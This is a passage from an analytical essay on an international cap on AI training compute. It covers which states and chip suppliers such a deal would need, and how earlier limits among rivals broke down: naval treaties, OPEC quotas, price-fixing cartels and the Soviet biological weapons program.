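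Kokotajlo's version gives other countries a larger role. Rodriguez and Cox write that the deal would begin with the United States and China but eventually include every country with a major AI program or a part of the chip supply chain. Each country would regulate its own companies, and all could check on the others. Research would be public, so countries that are now behind could catch up. This removes part of the reason to stay outside, since members could get the same technology legally.

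The countries that host the largest data centers would get the best terms and take the greatest risk. *A Short Summary of AI 2040* quotes the scenario's plan to pay Canada and Mongolia with money, jobs and a share in the new AI economy. Canada would host Chinese data centers and Mongolia American ones, because Canada is the least able to keep out the American army if the deal collapsed, and Mongolia the Chinese army. A host would want a high price for this risk, much of it in advance.

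The other countries are promised a share of future wealth but have no obvious way to collect it. Once they have accepted limits on their chips, they have little leverage if the two leaders keep the money. A vote would give them some protection, but the critic in *AI 2040* expects China to object to any body in which democracies could outvote it. Another commenter on the same post warned that the powers running such a deal could agree among themselves to leave everyone else powerless. Countries that share this fear may prefer to keep some chips of their own.

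### Whether only a few states matter

Alexander's view that other countries can do little with AI rests on how few places make chips. According to MIRI, American companies, mostly Nvidia, design the great majority of AI chips. TSMC makes almost all of the processors, using only a couple of plants, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. Three companies in South Korea and the United States dominate the special memory that AI chips need. China is trying to reproduce each step, but its progress is slow. If the United States, its close allies and China joined the treaty, a country outside it could hardly make modern AI chips, and the chips it already had would wear out or become obsolete.

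This is a good argument for a small coalition, but one of six or seven states rather than two or three. The coalition needs Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan, and any of them that knew the cap depended on it could demand a large payment. In the running example, the two rivals gain 0.64 each after paying for inspections, so together they could offer the suppliers at most 1.28 in total for signing. The suppliers might accept less under American pressure, since they rely on the United States for their defense.

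Existing chips are more widely spread than chip factories. Epoch AI estimates that about 18% of AI computing power is outside the United States and China. China, which everyone agrees a cap must include, has 10%. For now, the 18% is much less dangerous than China's share because dozens of governments and companies control it, and few of them could train a leading model.

That could change if several countries pooled their resources. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) argues that "bridge powers", meaning countries other than the two leaders, the United States and China, could build frontier AI together. Of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, 87 come from or work in these countries, and the report suggests that their governments could call some of them home. Many of them presumably work in American laboratories and might not want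 to leave. The report also concedes that keeping up with the leaders would probably take significantly more money. A pause would make this easier, since the leaders would stop advancing.

Governments are already trying to depend less on the United States and China for AI. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index from the Washington think tank CNAS, tracks 185 national projects, 59% of them for infrastructure such as data centers and supercomputers. The consultancy Deloitte cites a study in which American and Chinese companies managed 90% of AI computing power, and predicts that the remaining 10% will probably double by 2030. Developers can also quickly shift new data centers to other countries. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that investors' returns depend more on how soon a country can supply power than on energy prices or tax breaks, so any country with spare electricity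 and fast permits could attract new data centers.

Most of these projects still use chips from the same few suppliers, so a coalition could cut off new deliveries. It could not easily recover chips already delivered, and those chips become more dangerous as better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for training. The United States and China could therefore probably start a pause of two or three years with only the chip suppliers' cooperation. MIRI's pause could last decades and Plan A's deal runs to 2040, long enough for a middle power to become able to train above the cap. Such a country would be cheaper to bring in now, while it still needs the coalition's chips.

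## How earlier limits among rivals broke down

A limit can still fail after every important state has joined. Since 1920, rival states have accepted limits on their warships, oil output and biological weapons, and companies in many industries have secretly agreed to limit their sales. Some members cheated on these agreements. Others spent their money on things the agreements did not cover, quarreled over their shares or openly left.

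### The naval treaties, 1922 to 1936

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were building battleships that their taxpayers did not want to pay for. In February 1922 they agreed in Washington to scrap many of these ships and to hold the total tonnage of their battleships and battlecruisers to a ratio of 5:5:3. France and Italy accepted smaller shares.

Japanese naval planners had wanted 70% of the American tonnage, not the 60% the treaty allowed. But Japan's navy minister saw that a treaty would also shrink the American fleet, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. The United States and Britain agreed not to strengthen most of their Pacific island bases, which made it harder for an American fleet to fight near Japan. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, for the next five years the members scrapped ships exactly as the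 treaty required.

They also began to compete in building other types of ships. The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons but did not limit their number, as the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Washington Naval Treaty* explains. All five navies were soon building cruisers of about that size. A conference in Geneva in 1927 failed to stop this, partly because Britain wanted more cruisers than the United States would accept.

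The three largest navies finally limited cruisers, destroyers and submarines in London in 1930. Japan was allowed almost 70% as much total tonnage as the United States in these smaller ships, but only about 60% as much in heavy cruisers. To make this easier for Japan to accept, the United States agreed to delay its last heavy cruisers until 1938, so Japan would still have about 72% of the American heavy cruiser tonnage in 1935.

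The new limits led countries to build substitutes for the restricted ships. The treaty defined heavy cruisers as those with guns larger than 6.1 inches, so Japan built the big *Mogami* class with fifteen 6.1-inch guns and designed the ships to take larger ones later. The United States responded with similar ships. The treaty also exempted vessels of up to 600 tons. Japan loaded so many weapons onto one class of small torpedo boats that one capsized in a storm in 1934.

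A limit on training compute would similarly encourage developers to shift their efforts, for example into better algorithms or into running permitted models for longer on each problem. The naval powers took eight years to close the gap they had left for cruisers, and AI developers could exploit such a gap much faster.

### Overweight ships and a lawful exit

Several navies cheated by building ships heavier than they declared. The treaties counted a ship's "standard displacement", its weight when ready for sea but without fuel or reserve water for the boilers. Naval Gazing (2018), a hobbyist's site, points out that no ship was ever in that condition, so a foreign observer could not check the figure directly. The site describes the *Mogami* class as probably the worst case. Japan declared the ships at 8,500 tons, but they were at least 1,000 tons heavier.

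Britain discovered one violation by luck. In 1936 an explosion damaged the Italian cruiser *Gorizia*, which went into dry dock at Gibraltar for repairs. British staff there found that it was well over the 10,000-ton limit, but Britain did not raise the matter publicly. Germany's cheating was bolder. In 1935 Britain agreed that Germany could build a fleet 35% as large as its own if it followed the other treaties' rules, according to Naval Gazing (2019). Germany then declared the battleship *Bismarck* at 35,000 tons and built it at nearly 42,000.

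The extra weight allowed thicker armor or more guns but did little to change the balance between whole fleets. Foreign observers could still count the ships, which took years to build. The treaties could therefore survive a good deal of cheating, and they ended because Japan decided to leave.

Opposition to the naval treaties had been growing in Tokyo since 1922. Admiral Kanji Kato, who led the opponents within the navy, nearly blocked the 1930 agreement. A nationalist shot the prime minister who had pushed it through, and Kato's allies gradually forced its supporters out of senior posts. By 1934 Japan was demanding the same maximum for all three navies, but the United States and Britain refused.

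On December 29, 1934, Japan gave notice under Article XXIII that the Washington treaty would end after December 31, 1936. *Chronik der Staatsverträge* (1935) reproduces the letter. In the U.S. State Department's *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934* (1934), Secretary of State Cordell Hull expressed regret but accepted that any nation could decline to renew a treaty. American diplomats wrote in a telegram published by the State Department that Japan had a legal right to leave, but had acted illegally by violating a separate treaty on China. Japan's delegates walked out of the last naval talks in January 1936.

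Historians disagree about whether a stronger threat could have kept Japan in the naval treaties. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Disarmament in Perspective* (1968) argues that American public opinion left President Roosevelt no way to put pressure on Japan. With more freedom, he might have threatened a new naval race. But Roosevelt had already begun a large building program, and the U.S. Naval Institute notes that American and British leaders were confident of winning a race. Japan left anyway, so a stronger threat probably would not have changed its mind.

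The treaties had also become less valuable to their members. In 1922, governments expected lower military spending to help their economies. By the mid-1930s, they had found that borrowing to build warships could create jobs. In the running example's terms, the gap between C and R had narrowed without anyone cheating.

Some critics of later arms control blamed the naval treaties for leaving the United States unprepared for the Second World War, according to Arms Control Wonk (2012). The treaties were not solely to blame, because for years the United States chose to keep its fleet below their limits.

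An exit clause that requires notice can make a treaty's collapse less dangerous. Japan gave two years' notice, and a battleship took longer than that to build, so its rivals had time to respond. Under a training cap, the usefulness of such notice would depend on how long the departing state must stay within the cap and whether inspectors can still check that it does.

### Oil quotas

The Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) first assigned its members production quotas in 1982. If members together sell less oil, the price rises, but each member earns more by selling extra at the higher price. From 1982 to 2009, OPEC as a whole exceeded its quotas 96% of the time. Its nine main members produced 10% more than their quotas on average, an excess of about 1.8 million barrels a day.

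OPEC members' overproduction rarely stayed secret for long, because traders and journalists track tankers. OPEC also hired a Dutch accounting firm in the 1980s to audit its members, but some withheld the records it needed. Other members sought exemptions. Nigeria, for example, has argued that some of its crude should count as condensate, a light oil that comes up with natural gas and is not covered by the quotas.

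Saudi Arabia made up for other OPEC members' overproduction by cutting its own output from about 10 million barrels a day in 1981 to little more than 2 million in the summer of 1985. Its oil income fell from $119 billion in 1981 to $26 billion in 1985.

An example shows why the largest producer took on this burden and why it eventually stopped. Suppose that cutting output by 1 million barrels a day raises the price from $30 to $33 a barrel, and that production costs nothing.

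| Output before the cut, in millions of barrels a day | Income before | Income after | Change per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | $360 million | $363 million | +$3 million |
| 4 | $120 million | $99 million | −$21 million |
| 2 | $60 million | $33 million | −$27 million |

A very large producer gains from cutting output even if nobody else does, because it earns the higher price on the many barrels it still sells. A small producer bears most of the cost of its own cut, while most of the benefit goes to others. But each cut leaves the large producer with fewer barrels to sell at the higher price, until it too would do better to sell more.

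A large producer may have other reasons to cut output. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) cites a theory that a low-cost producer can save a cartel in a slump by cutting its own output, which keeps weaker members from going bankrupt and abandoning the agreement. Saudi Arabia's large reserves also give it more reason to care about oil prices decades ahead. Its size, however, makes it hard for the other members to punish Saudi Arabia.

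In September 1985 Saudi Arabia stopped holding back its output and went on to more than double it. It offered refiners contracts that guaranteed them a profit whatever the oil price. Oil fell from nearly $30 a barrel in late 1985 to about $10 in mid-1986. This punished every exporter, including those that had kept to their quotas. Saudi Arabia also hoped to win back customers from producers outside OPEC, such as Britain and Norway. The price war led OPEC's members to agree on new quotas in December 1986, but cheating continued.

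One later dispute over quotas contributed to a war. In 1990 Iraq accused Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates of costing it billions of dollars by overproducing oil, and it invaded Kuwait that August. Iraq had other motives, including its debts to Kuwait and a claim to Kuwaiti territory.

### Oil discipline since 2016

In 2016 OPEC formed a wider group, OPEC+, with Russia and other exporters. When Russia refused to cut production further in March 2020, Saudi Arabia started another price war. The pandemic was also destroying demand, and within weeks the group agreed to its largest cuts ever. Members that exceeded their new quotas had to promise extra cuts later, and some missed those targets as well. This arrangement was much like the shifting obligations that Heitzig and colleagues propose for climate treaties.

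In 2025 Saudi Arabia tried a milder punishment, pushing the group to restore 2.2 million barrels a day of production in five months instead of the planned 18. It was warning members that they would lose the benefit of Saudi restraint if they kept cheating. Iraq, which had long overproduced, briefly kept to its target that spring.

The UAE left OPEC in 2026 to produce more than its quota allowed, according to the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank. The country had already exceeded its quota in 69% of the months between 2017 and 2022. Like Japan in the 1930s, it had spent years building capacity and had come to see its share as too small.

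OPEC+ members' compliance with their quotas in late 2026 is a poor test of discipline because the conflict between Iran and the United States disrupted Gulf exports for months. MEED's *Opec+ keeps December oil output targets steady* (2026) reported in November that most Gulf members were still producing well below their targets. Waters's *OPEC+ delays decision on production quotas* reports that the group has since put off decisions on future quotas until June 2027 and delayed a review of each member's capacity. If members with more capacity get larger quotas, they have a reason to build more. States would likewise have a reason to acquire more chips if a training cap based their allowances on how many they had.

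Analysts disagree about how much OPEC's quotas restrain its members. The Cato Institute (2023) concludes from the cheating and lack of enforcement that OPEC is more a political club than an effective cartel. Between 1982 and 2009, changes in quotas explained less than 2% of the monthly changes in the nine main members' output. OPEC members also did not use up their reserves significantly more slowly than comparable non-members, though weak evidence suggests that Saudi Arabia did. On this view, the quotas are another of the shallow agreements that Downs and colleagues describe, which require little of their members.

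Saudi Arabia could partly make up for overproduction elsewhere because a barrel it holds back offsets an extra barrel from Iraq. A training cap has no such remedy, because if China secretly trains a dangerous model, the United States can't make the world safer by training less.

### How long private cartels last

Companies that fix prices can't ask a court to enforce their agreement, so they must enforce it themselves, as rival states must with a treaty. *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2010) examined 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had convicted since 1990. They lasted 8.1 years on average, with a median of 7 and a range of 1 to 29.

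| Main cause of the break-up | Cartels | Average life in years |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation by the authorities | 49 | 4.0 to 8.8, depending on how it began |
| A member confessed in return for amnesty | 17 | 10.3 |
| Growth of producers outside the cartel | 7 | 6.4 |
| Cheating | 6 | 7.7 |
| Unknown | 2 | 4.5 |

Cheating was common in cartels but rarely ended them, and many tolerated a little of it for years. Confessions are harder to interpret, because a company may confess only after its cartel has stopped being profitable. The French company Rhône-Poulenc reported one cartel to the authorities after Monsanto, an outside producer, had made it largely useless, but kept quiet about another in which two companies controlled the whole world market.

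How a cartel handled cheating was closely linked to its survival. A third of the cartels required a company that sold more than its share to make up for it, usually by buying goods from members that had sold too little. In any year, these cartels were about 86% less likely than the rest to break up for reasons other than an investigation. Cartels that actually punished cheats, for example with a price war, were about four times as likely to break up in this way.

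This doesn't prove that compensation keeps cartels together or that punishment breaks them up. Members that trust each other may find it easier to agree on compensation, and members already in serious dispute are more likely to retaliate. The estimates are also based on only 32 break-ups. But they fit the theory that a threat works best when nobody has to carry it out. Nearly all the cartels in the sample had a threat of retaliation, but only 19% are known to have used it.

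Compensation also requires members to know what the others have sold. About 80% of the cartels exchanged sales or price data, and some hired auditors. About 80% also divided up customers or territories, which can make cheating easier to trace. Only one member of the vitamin B2 cartel made the vitamin in Japan, so the Swiss company Hoffmann-La Roche could monitor that member through Japanese export statistics.

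The results offer some support for the idea that impatience undermines cooperation. A cartel was more than three times as likely to break up from within when a member earned too little to pay interest on its debts. General interest rates made no clear difference among the 81 cartels. But Levenstein and Suslow's *Price-Fixing Hits Home*, which covers more than 500 American cases from 1961 to 2013, found that cartels were more likely to break up when real interest rates were high.

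The earlier survey by Levenstein and Suslow covers older cartels, many of them legal. In detailed studies of 19 industries, new competitors ended just over a third of the cartel episodes, disputes over terms ended about a quarter, wars and legal action ended another quarter, and cheating ended less than a tenth. Broader statistical studies attribute between 24% and 59% of break-ups to internal conflict, but they count cheating and open disagreement together.

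Two of the older cases closely parallel a training cap. Before the First World War, the American company Dow and German producers divided the world market for bromine. When the war stopped German exports, Dow realized that the Germans could no longer punish it and began selling in their territories. Swedish brewers did better with a gradual approach. After a decade of largely unsuccessful talks, they formed a cartel with better controls in 1894, and another, formed in 1906, lasted 50 years. States that expect to need a training cap might likewise benefit from practicing on a smaller agreement, if they have time.

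### The Soviet germ weapons program

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons, but it has no inspectors. A state that suspected a breach could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The United States had already given up its own germ weapons in 1969, so it had little to lose by signing.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons program. In the early 1970s it set up a network called Biopreparat, which developed weapons under cover of civilian drug and vaccine research. The whole program eventually employed tens of thousands of people. The convention allows work on defenses against disease, so many laboratories and much equipment looked legitimate from outside.

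In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The United States raised its suspicions in 1980 but could not prove them, and some American scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible. One of them, the biologist Matthew Meselson, later led a team to the city. In 1994 the team showed that most of the victims had been in a narrow zone downwind of the plant on the same day.

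The clearest evidence of the Soviet biological weapons program came from Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed one of its institutes. He defected to Britain in 1989 and described the program's scale. The American and British governments pressed Mikhail Gorbachev in private, and teams from both countries visited several sites in 1991. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the program in 1992 and ordered it to stop. Russia agreed to further visits, but these ended within a few years, and Western inspectors never got into the main military laboratories.

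No one punished the breach in kind. The United States had nuclear weapons and saw little military use for biological weapons, so restarting its own program would have brought it few benefits and new dangers. In Gan's game, the United States corresponds to a victim that prefers to wait.

Mistrust also helped sustain the program. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat, believed the Americans secretly had a program too. He changed his mind after visiting American sites in December 1991 and left for the United States the next year. His account suggests that inspections might have weakened one motive for cheating, though a government that wanted the weapons could have found other reasons to cheat.

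Negotiators spent years on an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001. In an example of the dilemma that Coe and Vaynman describe, it argued that inspectors would miss violations while exposing the secrets of drug companies and biodefense laboratories.

### Which kinds of failure mattered most

| Limit | Cheating | How others found out | What ended or weakened the limit |
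|---|---|---|---|
| Naval treaties | Some ships were heavier than declared | Dockyard checks and later records | Competition in cruisers, then Japan's lawful exit |
| Oil quotas | Routine overproduction | Tanker tracking and trade data | Price wars, outside producers and departures |
| 81 private cartels | Common, but usually minor | Shared sales data and audits | Mostly prosecutors, then confessions, outsiders and cheating |
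| Biological Weapons Convention | A very large secret program | An accident and defectors | The convention survives without inspections |

Secret breaches defeated the main purpose of only one of these earlier limits, the Biological Weapons Convention. The Soviet Union could hide germ weapons in ordinary-looking laboratories, which no other member had a right to inspect. Small training sites can also look ordinary, so a training cap without a reliable count of chips could resemble that convention more than the naval treaties.

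Substitution, in which states build more of the weapons a treaty doesn't limit, did the most damage in the naval case. It can weaken a limit without any violation for inspectors to report. Negotiators can respond only by extending the limit to those weapons, which means another argument over shares.

Disputes over shares were the most widespread problem, and they often led to open withdrawal. Japan wanted naval parity, the UAE wanted a larger oil quota, and almost every cartel in the older case studies had bargaining problems. Shares usually reflect the balance of power when the parties sign, so a member that has since grown stronger has more reason to demand a new deal or leave. China might do the same if a cap locked in a large American lead while China's own chip supply grew.

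Secret cheating is still a serious danger with AI. Even the Soviet germ weapons did not give Moscow control over its rivals, but a secret training program could give a state a decisive advantage before anyone found it.

### What the historical record misses

Four well-known cases can't show how often limits fail. Prosecutors chose which cartels entered Levenstein and Suslow's sample of 81, so it misses those that collapsed too quickly to attract attention and those that nobody caught. Treaty records are also incomplete, because states announce withdrawals but a secret breach enters the record only if somebody discovers it. If historians learned of every withdrawal but only one secret breach in three, a record with three withdrawals for every known breach would mean that the two were equally common.

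The Soviet biological weapons program came to light largely because of a leak and a few people who talked. Without them, historians might still count the Biological Weapons Convention as a success. Some agreements that look successful today may also have been secretly breached.

Limits that work attract less attention than those that end in war or scandal, which creates an opposite bias as well. The United States and Britain agreed in 1817 to limit their warships on the Great Lakes, and the agreement still applies between the United States and Canada. In 1930 Greece and Turkey promised to give each other six months' notice before ordering a new warship, because neither could afford a race. Turkey and the Soviet Union made a similar agreement in 1931. According to the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, it lasted until 1945, when the Soviet Union's ambitions came to outweigh its interest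 in saving money.
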